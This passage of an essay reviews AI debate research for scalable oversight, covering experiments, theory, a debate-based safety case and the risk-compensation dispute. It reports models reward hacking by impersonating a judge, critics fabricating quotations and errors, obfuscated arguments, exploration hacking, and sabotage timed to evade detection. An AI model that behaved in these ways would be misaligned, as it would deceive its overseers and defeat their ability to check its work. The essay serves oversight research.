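| People judging models (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models judging models (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered about three fifths of the accuracy that model judges lost by not reading it.

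Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. In the strongest version, a model wrote 16 drafts of each argument and a second model picked the one most likely to sway a judge. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Debaters also won more often when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. This supports the 2018 proposal's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, at least where a debater can prove a point with a genuine quotation.

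The experiment with human debaters trained no model, so it can't have made one more capable. Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive, but mostly by choosing among drafts, which leaves the model unchanged. A company might want persuasive models for selling things, but it would have no commercial reason to check whether two persuasive models arguing against each other leave a listener better informed than one model does.

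### Judges who can see the whole problem

In these experiments the judge's main handicap is that she hasn't read the story, and a debater who supplies quotations may help her just by finding the right passage. A person supervising a very capable AI system might instead see everything the system sees and still fail to follow its reasoning.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested other kinds of handicap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using nine sets of questions. In three of them, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included maths, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

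Debate beat consultancy throughout. Beating a judge who answered alone was harder. When the article was hidden, debate did so for every judge except Gemma, though all of them did better still if they could read the article themselves. On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 somewhat and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, while Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than alone. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters, so its result is little evidence about supervision.

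The researchers also let the models choose which answer to defend, as a real assistant would. A judge who heard only a consultant tended to accept its answer, right or wrong. A lab that trained a model on such verdicts would reward it for mistakes it already believed. When an opponent could object, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

All these models are old by now, and experiments with newer ones give a more detailed picture. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of debater and judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with a critic that was free to agree with the proposed answer. Debate helped in the three most capable pairings, where it raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

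In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests checking, before relying on debate, whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds a set of maths problems and then describes debate as helpful once the judge is above a certain level of capability, which is an awkward limit for a method meant to help weak judges.

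Elasky and colleagues did not train any models. Their result would still interest a lab that uses one model to grade another, because accepting a wrong answer during training reinforces the bad reasoning that produced it.

Human judges have responded differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements before and after the debate.

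| Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The paper also reports that the benefit extended to related questions the debate had not covered, with accuracy rising from 50.6% to 58.4%. Its own significance test gives *p* = 1.0 for that change, so the data don't support the claim. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 just missed the usual threshold for significance.

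*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also supports the case for human judges. People judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10%. People with mainstream beliefs benefited most, but sceptics who had started out wrong also moved towards the accurate view.

### Training models to win

The 2018 proposal was a method for training models, but almost nobody tested it as one for six years. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, by having it debate copies of itself on the story questions. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, further trained to imitate human verdicts.

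Over this training, the model's win rate against versions of itself from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters were not rewarded for making the judge accurate. When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants in a similar way, they became more convincing but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted the story nearly twice as much as before, while the trained consultants repeated themselves. One weakness of the test is that the judge was a far more capable model than the debaters, although it had not read the story.

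Arnesen and colleagues then asked where the benefit of debate comes from.

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The two sides can reply to each other only in the last row, and this adds just two points. Most of the benefit comes from hearing both sides. The 2018 proposal had relied on refutation, with each reply exposing the flaw in the one before. In the 2024 tests at Google DeepMind, three rounds were no better than one, and Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing. So there is evidence that an opponent helps, but much less evidence that a long exchange does. People who only want better answers could find this useful too, but they compare final answers and would not usually measure how much each part of the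 exchange helps a judge.

This training did make a model better at persuading a judge, but the model was small and the task narrow, so the improvement hardly advanced the frontier. The technique behind it is more general. Arnesen and colleagues modified a common training method to account for how much better one answer is than another, and Nvidia introduced a nearly identical formula at about the same time. Nvidia therefore independently invented the part that labs could use for ordinary training. Arnesen and colleagues mention no such counterpart for the finding about judges.

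The clearest case of debate making the debating model more capable came in August 2026, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains one model using another model's verdicts as the reward. Such training often leads to reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judging model's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

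Their experiment used competition-style maths problems. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge was a smaller model that did not change during training. It voted eight times on whether Alice was right. If *r* is the share of votes for Alice, the rewards are

Alice's reward = *r*

Bob's reward = 1 − *r*

so if six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

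Without Bob, Alice soon learned to cheat by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions after 30% of the training and in almost all of them after 60%. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key.

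Debate training thus made Alice about two points better at maths than the same training without a critic. A lab wouldn't use it for maths, because the answer key works better, but it might for tasks without one if the result carries over to them, which nobody has shown yet. The paper also can't have influenced the products and methods that other labs released before it came out.

Some of the paper's findings matter to a supervisor but not to someone who only wants Alice's answers. With no length limit on his criticism, Bob won almost every time by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them. When they weakened the judge, Bob made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. In a version where they also told Bob to mislead the judge, he was vague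 at first and often missed Alice's mistakes, but later in training he invented errors and the judge believed him. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have called that a success, even though Bob's criticism would have misled anyone who relied on it to judge Alice's work.

Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob with the true answers. Bob quickly learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. This resembles the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured between detecting a flaw and explaining it. Letting Alice answer Bob's criticism did help in one case, when the judge was weakened. It brought Alice's accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge.

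A 2026 test by Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, casts some doubt on whether the critic needs training. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution. A weaker model, acting as the judge, scored every combination, so the researchers could calculate which solution would win against a stronger or weaker critic. On 28 problems, adding a critic generally led to better solutions than selecting for the judge's approval without one. Choosing the strongest criticisms had no measurable further effect.

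Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that training with a fixed critic was no better than training without one. The two results may be compatible, because Arcadia Alignment only chose among solutions that the model would have written anyway, whereas a model that trains for many steps can learn what a fixed critic overlooks.

### Lies that nobody can locate

All these experiments assume that when one side is wrong, the other can locate the error. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Beth Barnes described a case in which it can't.

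Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. It equals 83 × 97, but imagine that neither debater can find these factors. Bob still knows that Alice is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors.

Alice argues that if 8,051 had factors other than 1 and itself, one of them would be between 2 and 89, since 90 × 90 is more than 8,051. She claims that no number in that range divides it, then splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. The judge has time to check only one division, so Bob has to pick the half where her claim is false, then keep picking halves the same way until a single number is left.

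Only one of the 88 numbers, 83, exposes Alice. If Bob has to guess, he will probably end at some other number. The judge will divide 8,051 by it, find a remainder, and decide that Alice was right. With a number hundreds of digits long, chosen to be hard to factor, Bob would have practically no chance, because no known method lets an ordinary computer factor such a number in a reasonable time.

In the prime-counting game from the 2018 paper, Bob could always name the wrong half because he had unlimited computing power. Here he has only about as much as Alice, which is not enough to find the flaw in her argument. Alice only has to produce an argument with so many plausible steps that nobody can find the bad one, and she doesn't need to know where it is herself.

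The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because Alice's honest argument would look exactly the same if the number really were prime. A judge who knew the quick test for primes could settle this question, but there is no such test for most claims that matter, such as the claim that a large program has no security hole.

A lab with an answer key would never run into this problem, because it would mark Alice's answer wrong without reading her argument. The problem only arises when the judge has to decide from the argument itself, which may be why it was found by people who wanted to use debate for supervision. Language models have not yet been a good test of how serious the problem is, and Arnesen and colleagues do not rule out that stronger models would find strategies of this kind.

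### What the theory can promise

Theorists have since looked for rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can still win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. According to Elasky and colleagues, the honest debater needs only an amount of computation that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. The judge needs less computation than either debater. For a problem of size 100, an honest debater taking 100² (10,000) steps could face a dishonest one taking 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰).

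This removes the least realistic assumption of the 2018 analogy. It still works only if a feasible amount of computation is enough for the honest side, which isn't true in the factoring example. The same three theorists returned to that problem in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes their protocol as progress on obfuscated arguments, and Elasky and colleagues say it aims to reduce the risk from them. Neither source describes it as a solution for every case.

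*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and others, analyses how much human attention debate requires, using a measure called debate query complexity. In computer science, query complexity usually means the number of pieces of information a procedure has to look at before it can answer. For debate, it concerns how little a person can look at and still reach the right verdict. This matters in practice because an expert's time may be the scarcest resource in supervision.

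Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the theory of debate guarantees accurate supervision only once training has converged, when neither debater can improve any further against the judge. We can therefore infer little from it about a model that hasn't learned the best strategy. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, Voudouris and others showed in 2026 that a judge's systematic errors could also let dishonest debaters win, and suggested that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

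The same paper tested juries. Weighted voting gave human judges their best result, but no kind of jury significantly helped model judges. When several copies of one model discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one did, even when the correct minority had been more confident.

A correct verdict may not be enough for safety, because rules that reward it do not control what else the judge comes to believe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) separates the honesty of an answer from the safety of the whole exchange. Suppose two systems debate whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and the judge correctly decides that it does. Even if every statement was true, the choice of facts could have made the side effects seem much milder to her.

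Small changes to the rules can also reverse what debaters have reason to do. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, analyses a game in which several AI agents choose between a true and a false answer one after another, then present evidence for their choices. A person picks the better-supported answer and then, at random, one of the agents who gave it. An agent's payoff is

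*U* = *I* + *ε* × *H*

where *I* is 1 if the person picks that agent, *H* is 1 if the person's answer is correct, and *ε* is how much the agent cares about that. Suppose *ε* is slightly negative, so that the agents mildly prefer the person to be wrong, and that true answers are slightly easier to support. With an even number of agents, all of them tell the truth. With an odd number, all of them lie.

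The cases with two and three agents show why. If the first of two agents lies, the second can win alone by telling the truth, because the evidence for the truth is slightly stronger. The first agent foresees this, so both tell the truth. With three agents, the answer that two of them support wins. If the first two disagree, the third decides the winner, and it sides with the liar because it slightly prefers to mislead the person. The first two foresee this, so they lie. If the agents are slightly benevolent and the truth is slightly harder to support, the pattern reverses.

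This very simplified model assumes perfect foresight, tiny preferences, and a person who ignores that the agents select their evidence. It shows that adding another debater, which sounds like a safeguard, can remove the reason to be honest, but not that real debates need an even number of debaters.

These theoretical papers didn't train any models, so they didn't make any more capable. Their mathematics comes from complexity theory and game theory, so someone in those fields could have proved similar theorems out of curiosity. One debate paper that Sornwanee cites, *Playing large games with oracles and AI debate* (2024), by Chen and others, appeared at a workshop on markets for AI agents, which suggests some interest beyond oversight. But raising a model's test scores doesn't require knowing how much computing power an honest debater needs, so commercial demand would not have produced this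 work.

### The nearest equivalents outside safety research

Other researchers have studied judges, persuasion and training through debate separately. The best example is their work on the biases of model judges. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Zheng and others, who found that strong language models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time when they grade answers. These judges also tend to favour long answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they wrote themselves. People would have discovered these biases without debate research, because anyone who uses models as graders needs to know about them. Bob's success with long criticisms in the 2026 experiment is another example of the bias towards length.

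Researchers have also used debate to make judges better. In 2023 Chan and others had several models debate the quality of a piece of text to grade it more accurately. This resembles the experiments on weak judges, but Kenton and colleagues explain that their own judges were weaker than the debaters, while the judges in this other line of research are about as strong as the debaters. Such research can show whether discussion improves a group's verdict, but not whether someone less capable than the group should believe it.

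The closest equivalent for training is *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), which trains one model to answer alone and to revise its answer after reading a debate, with rewards based on an answer key. The model got better at debating and more accurate by itself. This is the more obvious experiment for a lab that wants a more capable model, and it has no judge to persuade or deceive. The experiment would not have revealed that a critic can fabricate quotations while the answers improve.

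Safety researchers' most useful finding for a lab is that adding a critic improves the rewards a model judge gives. It is also the finding that outsiders were most likely to make soon on their own, so its absence would have mattered least. Trying a critic is an obvious step for anyone whose model has learned to fool the judge, and DeepSeek built something similar for mathematical proofs nine months before Kenton and colleagues published their experiment. Safety researchers may have brought the result forward by a few months.

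Labs have much less reason to test debate with human judges than with model judges. A model can grade millions of answers cheaply, while Khan and colleagues needed more than a thousand hours of paid human time for one study. Results from model judges are also a poor substitute for results from people. In the October 2026 experiments, debate made people more accurate, did little for most of the weaker models, and may have made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate. A lab that had tested debate only on model judges like these could reasonably have dropped it without learning that it helps people.

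## What is lost if the oversight research is not done

Debate research is worth a few days of acceleration only if people need what they learn from it about supervision. The 2026 training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggests why they might. The researchers had an answer key, so they could tell that their model was earning ever higher rewards by cheating. A company that trained a model in the same way to do AI research would see only the rising reward. If nobody at the company could do the research as well as the model, reading its work might not reveal the cheating either.

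### A safety case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Irving, worked out in detail what debate would have to achieve to prevent this. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. Theirs is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. It sets out the argument a developer would have to make and marks the steps that nobody can currently support.

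In their scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take a person one or two weeks to answer. It works for perhaps twelve hours and sends back the equivalent of a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked data or a deliberately misleading experiment.

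The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. When both sides play that well, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, *ε′*.
3. While the company is using the model, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, *ε*.
4. In this setting, a model with an error rate of *ε* can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

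The second claim depends most directly on the rules of debate. Nobody can check the model's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with those of an imaginary procedure, M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge rule on each path through them. M would take far too much computation to run. The developer has to show that M would nearly always reach the truth, and that a single well-played debate gives almost the same answer as M.

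For the third claim, the company keeps training the model while using it. It holds debates about each answer and action, on questions such as whether this was the right next step, and regularly retrains the model on the results. The finished paper is checked more strictly, because it has to survive several separate debates.

An invented example illustrates the fourth claim. Suppose the model takes 10,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them are bad, so an average run contains ten bad actions. If effective sabotage takes at least fifty in one run, and the errors are independent, sabotage has practically no chance of succeeding. But a model that wanted to cause harm could behave perfectly in four runs and save all fifty bad actions for the fifth, without changing the average. The developers reset the data centre after each run to make such planning harder. Buhl and colleagues note that copies of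 one model might coordinate anyway, because they come from the same underlying system.

All of this assumes a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do little damage. Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous systems probably won't meet that condition. They hope that an early, carefully contained system could do useful safety research before more dangerous ones exist.

### The missing steps

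Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. They name five areas that need work: better rules for debate, more experiments, a way to stop models from holding back during training, high-stakes settings, and the connection between honest answers and safe behaviour.

The rules have to deal with obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, in which Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. This is meant to keep Bob from losing just because he can't find the flaw. However, the method requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not change the final answer. When they do, the system gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful. Alice might also use a word in different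 senses in different claims, and a judge who sees only one of those claims wouldn't notice.

The theorists published the prover-estimator protocol later in 2025, and debate researchers have since made the most progress on rules and experiments. Buhl and colleagues had complained that most experiments used short debates and the same set of story questions. The 2026 experiments covered programming, puzzles and competition maths, and one of them trained the debaters. The results of that experiment were mixed for the safety case. Bob was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth, so the skilled play that the first claim depends on may take a long time to develop. A weakened judge also often believed Bob's invented quotations, which is the kind of systematic error that the second claim has to rule out.

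The researchers also worry about the judge's errors. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case. A commenter on the version UK AISI posted to a forum feared that debates would lead people into questions they had never considered, where their judgement is slow and unreliable. In a follow-up proposal, the institute's researchers assume that people are usually right about familiar kinds of question, and seek rules for reporting uncertainty when a debate moves too far from those kinds.

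One of the researchers compared this to Newtonian physics, which is wrong at extreme speeds but reliable in the range where people have tested it. A debater may be unable to explain the better theory to a judge, but could still convince her that the question falls outside the old theory's range. She would then know not to trust the old theory's answer, but she still wouldn't have the model's better answer.

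A more basic difficulty is that models may hold back during training, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. A model might deliberately avoid trying a strong counterargument to keep it hidden from people, so training never rewards it. From outside, this looks the same as failing to find the argument. One proposed test is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further against it. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing near its best. But Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap.

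A commenter on the forum version argued that a complete solution would be almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. If a model has learned a password that nobody else knows, trial and error would practically never find it, so training can't reward the model for revealing it. To guarantee that the model reveals everything people could check, they would need a model that is already disposed to reveal it. The argument seems right for a guarantee that covers every case, but the commenter also thought partial solutions were very achievable for models up to a certain level of ability.

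Large gaps remain in high-stakes settings and in the link between honesty and safety. Retraining a system after a mistake doesn't help when a single mistake could be a disaster. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates about many candidate actions before the system carries one out, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* has since described how a debater could mislead a judge using only true statements, which is a reason to doubt that correct answers are enough for safety.

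### Which parts labs would do anyway

Whether labs would do this work without safety researchers depends on what good supervision is for. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on debate, has described the goal as a reward that the AI cannot hack. He expects such a reward mainly to prevent reward hacking, but thinks it probably also makes scheming less likely. A scheming model behaves well to hide aims of its own.

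Another participant in that forum discussion thought the most important benefit was making models more useful, since a model that exploits its reward does its intended work less well. The participant thought bad rewards might make scheming somewhat more likely, but doubted that the effect was overwhelming. They also thought disasters from reward hacking would not come as a surprise, because weaker models would already have caused smaller problems in the same way.

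If that participant is right, labs have a strong commercial reason to do much of the work themselves. Shah was less sure, and thought bad rewards might have a large effect on scheming. He also argued that better rewards could improve safety even if they only made models more useful, because a developer could then get the same performance from a smaller model, which he thinks is less likely to scheme.

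Commercial pressure works best on mistakes that somebody notices. If a model's programs crash, customers complain and the company has to improve its training, but nobody complains about sabotage that goes undetected. A company can therefore be satisfied with a grader that is right 99% of the time, while a safety case also has to address whether a model could choose which 1% the grader gets wrong. A system that declines to answer questions when its argument is unstable is also harder to sell than one that always answers. One of UK AISI's researchers conceded that debate wouldn't be competitive if the questions people most needed answered were too far from what people could judge.

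Even a commercial reason may not be enough to make companies fix a problem. In a 2026 forum discussion, one safety researcher recalled expecting that companies wouldn't release models that obviously exploited their rewards, because this behavior would be easy to train away. The researcher now thinks that prediction was wrong and rates AI companies' competence lower than before. A dedicated research team can also fail to measure what matters. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike said that experiments done during his time at OpenAI on tasks without known answers had made the same mistake in what they measured. He added that it was now possible to run a clean experiment comparing the methods.

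Safety cases could create a demand for this research. According to Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind has committed to producing them for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. But a company can start with easier arguments, showing that a model can't do serious harm or, once it can, that safeguards would contain it if it tried. The company doesn't need to argue that the model is honest until both of those arguments fail. The first detailed sketch of such an honesty argument, by Buhl and colleagues, came from a government institute. Six years passed between the first proposal of debate and the first serious attempts to train language models with it, so a company that began the research only when it needed the results might begin too late.

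Safety researchers do the debate research that Google DeepMind pays for, so a world without safety-motivated debate research would lack that work too. The company's funding therefore doesn't show that labs would do the research without prompting. These researchers also hope debate will be more than a temporary measure. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, Shah rejected the view that the only part of the company's safety plans that could work for powerful AI is having AI systems do the safety research. One of his two clearest counterexamples was amplified oversight, the company's term for methods such as debate.

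Labs would therefore probably have built better graders and critics without this research. I see much less reason to think they would have tested debate on human judges, proved what an honest debater can achieve with limited computing power, or looked for signs that a model was holding back.

### Avoiding capabilities altogether

The AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued in 2022 that safety research should avoid raising general capabilities. Most debate research easily meets this standard, since the proofs and the experiments with human debaters involved no model training. Verifiers trained against deceptive models are harder to judge, because a lab could use them to train stronger models. The 2026 debate experiment probably fails a strict version of the standard, since the critic made the trained model slightly better at maths.

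The rule is useful in practice because a researcher who wants to justify a favourite project can easily persuade herself that others would have made the same discovery next month, or that her work will prevent a catastrophe. She would find it harder to dispute a rise in general test scores.

But the rule treats a capability that arrives three years early the same as one that arrives three days early. It is also awkward for scalable oversight, because a more accurate reward generally makes a model better at the task. Another participant in the 2026 forum discussion proposed that more safety researchers train AI systems to do alignment research well, but admitted that this blends into ordinary capabilities work and can be socially awkward for them.

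The rule is more useful for choosing between experiments when people would learn the same thing from each. Khan and colleagues, for example, could study more persuasive debaters with little effect on capabilities, because they mostly chose among drafts instead of training a new model.

### Partial solutions and overconfidence

A different objection would apply even if debate research had no effect on capabilities. A safety measure that only partly works may persuade people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Joe Collman made this objection in comments on the 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues, and Shah, a co-author, replied. Collman's side of the argument is collected in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*.

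Collman thought the research would probably produce a method that seemed to work before it produced one that did. Debate might prevent some failures, but confidence in it might also lead companies to build systems they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. He asked for a reason to expect the benefit to outweigh the harm.

Shah answered that one could say the same about any alignment work. Some dangerous failures will always remain, he said, so the argument seemed to imply that researchers should leave problems unsolved to keep people frightened. Collman denied this. He wanted safety research to continue, but with researchers considering risk compensation when they chose projects. He would have worried much less if only people as cautious as Shah were going to use the results.

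Shah doubted that the engineers who introduced seat belts had spent much time asking whether drivers would become more reckless. He argued that safety work in most fields had reduced risk without such analysis, so an argument implying that the analysis was necessary must be wrong.

Collman agreed about the other fields but thought AI differed in three ways. People can build AI systems without understanding them. A single failure may be impossible to recover from, so developers may not get to learn from it as car makers learn from crashes. The systems are also so general that nobody can list all the ways they might fail. Researchers tend to fix the problems they understand, so perceived risk may fall much further than actual risk.

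The size of such effects isn't obvious, even in simpler cases. According to *notes on risk compensation*, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, and the evidence from NASCAR racing is especially strong. The article also suggests that training with human feedback may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models.

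It offers a small model of a lab's choice. Let *C* be the capability of the system a lab releases, *S* the amount of safety work, and *P* the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Let *k* be how much better the lab considers a world without AI than a catastrophe. The lab chooses *C* to maximise

*P* × (*C* + *k*)

In a simple version, each additional unit of capability lowers *P* by the same proportion, and that proportion shrinks as *S* grows:

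*P* = e^(−*C*/*S*)

The lab's best choice is then *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. Suppose *k* is 1. When *S* is also 1, the lab releases nothing and everyone is safe. When *S* rises to 2, the lab chooses *C* = 1, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe falls to 61%. When *S* rises to 4, it chooses *C* = 3, and the probability falls to 47%. More safety work makes a catastrophe more likely because it makes more dangerous systems worth building.

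This depends on the lab always gaining a lot from more capability. Aircraft are a counterexample. Early safety improvements probably increased the number of crashes because they led more people to fly, when hardly anyone would have flown in machines as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. The article takes no position on which case AI resembles. In the model, the lab also knows the true risk, whereas Collman's main concern was that people would misjudge it.

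Shah thought part of Collman's argument concerned opportunity cost, not risk compensation. Risk compensation is when a driver speeds because she has a seat belt. If politicians see labs using debate and lose interest in a stricter law, the opportunity cost is the stronger measure that a weak one has displaced. He said the importance of this depended on how much people would pay for safety, how much time was left, and whether the stronger measure was feasible. He was pessimistic mainly about feasibility, and put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5%, and probably below 1%.

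Collman counted both as the same effect, since in each case people do something riskier because they feel safer. He also wanted to compare how much protection weak and strong measures would give. Shah replied that feeling safer had very little influence on the actions Collman had in mind. He expected capabilities research to continue at almost the same speed if all work on building safe AI stopped.

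Collman and Shah ended their discussion after finding the source of their disagreement. Collman thought disaster was very likely without impressive international coordination, whatever technical researchers achieved in the time available. He gave about a 25% chance that there is a low-risk way to use AI assistants to solve alignment without a huge slowdown, and a lower chance that people would find and follow it. Shah rejected the premise that technical work can't make much difference without such coordination, but he agreed that if it were true, much of that work, including debate, would look harmful because it weakens the will to coordinate.

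Shah's seat-belt argument shows that risk compensation isn't normally a reason to abandon safety work, but it doesn't show that the effect is small for AI. An AI company may have only the researchers' own results to judge whether a method works, so much depends on which results they publish. Collman was happier with research into how debate might fail than with attempts to raise its scores, and debate researchers have done a good deal of the former. They described obfuscated arguments, reported that debate sometimes makes weak judges worse, and found that a trained critic will invent errors. A company that reads those results should become less confident in debate, whereas risk compensation is a greater danger if the company reads only that debate made judges more accurate.

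### What the research has to repay

An illustrative calculation shows how much safety the research would have to provide. Suppose that delaying powerful AI by a year would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If debate research brings powerful AI forward by 15 days, the figure for twenty researchers who each contribute ten times the average, it costs

15/365 × 1 = 0.04 percentage points

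or about one chance in 2,400 of a catastrophe. The research is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than that.

To estimate the benefit, let *R* be the number of percentage points by which reliable supervision would reduce the risk. Let *p* be the probability that debate research leads to such supervision in time, and *c* the probability that nobody else would have done the necessary work. Overconfidence belongs in the calculation too, so let *q* be the probability that people trust debate when they shouldn't, and *x* the number of percentage points this adds to the risk. If *v* is the value of a year's delay in percentage points and *a* is the acceleration in days, then

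net benefit = *R* × *p* × *c* − *q* × *x* − *v* × *a*/365

All the inputs are invented. If *R* = 5, *p* = 5% and *c* = 50%, and we ignore overconfidence at first, the benefit is 0.125 points, about three times the cost. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Benefit | Harm from overconfidence | Cost of acceleration | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.125 | 0 | 0.041 | +0.084 |
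| Acceleration of 1.5 days | 0.125 | 0 | 0.004 | +0.121 |
| Acceleration of 146 days | 0.125 | 0 | 0.400 | −0.275 |
| A year's delay is worth 5 points | 0.125 | 0 | 0.205 | −0.080 |
| 10% chance that nobody else would do the work | 0.025 | 0 | 0.041 | −0.016 |
| 20% chance that overconfidence adds 1 point | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.041 | −0.116 |

With the starting values, the research remains worthwhile until the acceleration reaches about 46 days. That is a comfortable margin if the true figure is a day or two, but a single commercially important verifier could eliminate that margin. Overconfidence could reverse the result more easily, since an 8.4% chance of adding one point to the risk is enough. The same research has only a 2.5% chance of providing supervision that nobody else would have provided. Collman's objection therefore affects the result more than a few days of acceleration, and it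 is also the input with the least evidence.

Some of the inputs depend on one another. If other people would soon have done the same work, both the safety benefit and the acceleration shrink. The fifth row makes the oversight work easy to replace but keeps the acceleration at 15 days. The history of these methods suggests that the oversight work is harder to replace and the acceleration smaller, since labs found most of the commercially useful parts independently and had less interest in the rest.

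The value of delay also depends on how people use the time. A year could help if governments used it to agree on rules, or if researchers used it to learn how to supervise stronger models. If the value comes mainly from the research, stopping debate research to gain 15 days would make those days worth less. If a delay allowed a less careful developer to catch up, *v* could be negative, and the acceleration would then be a benefit.
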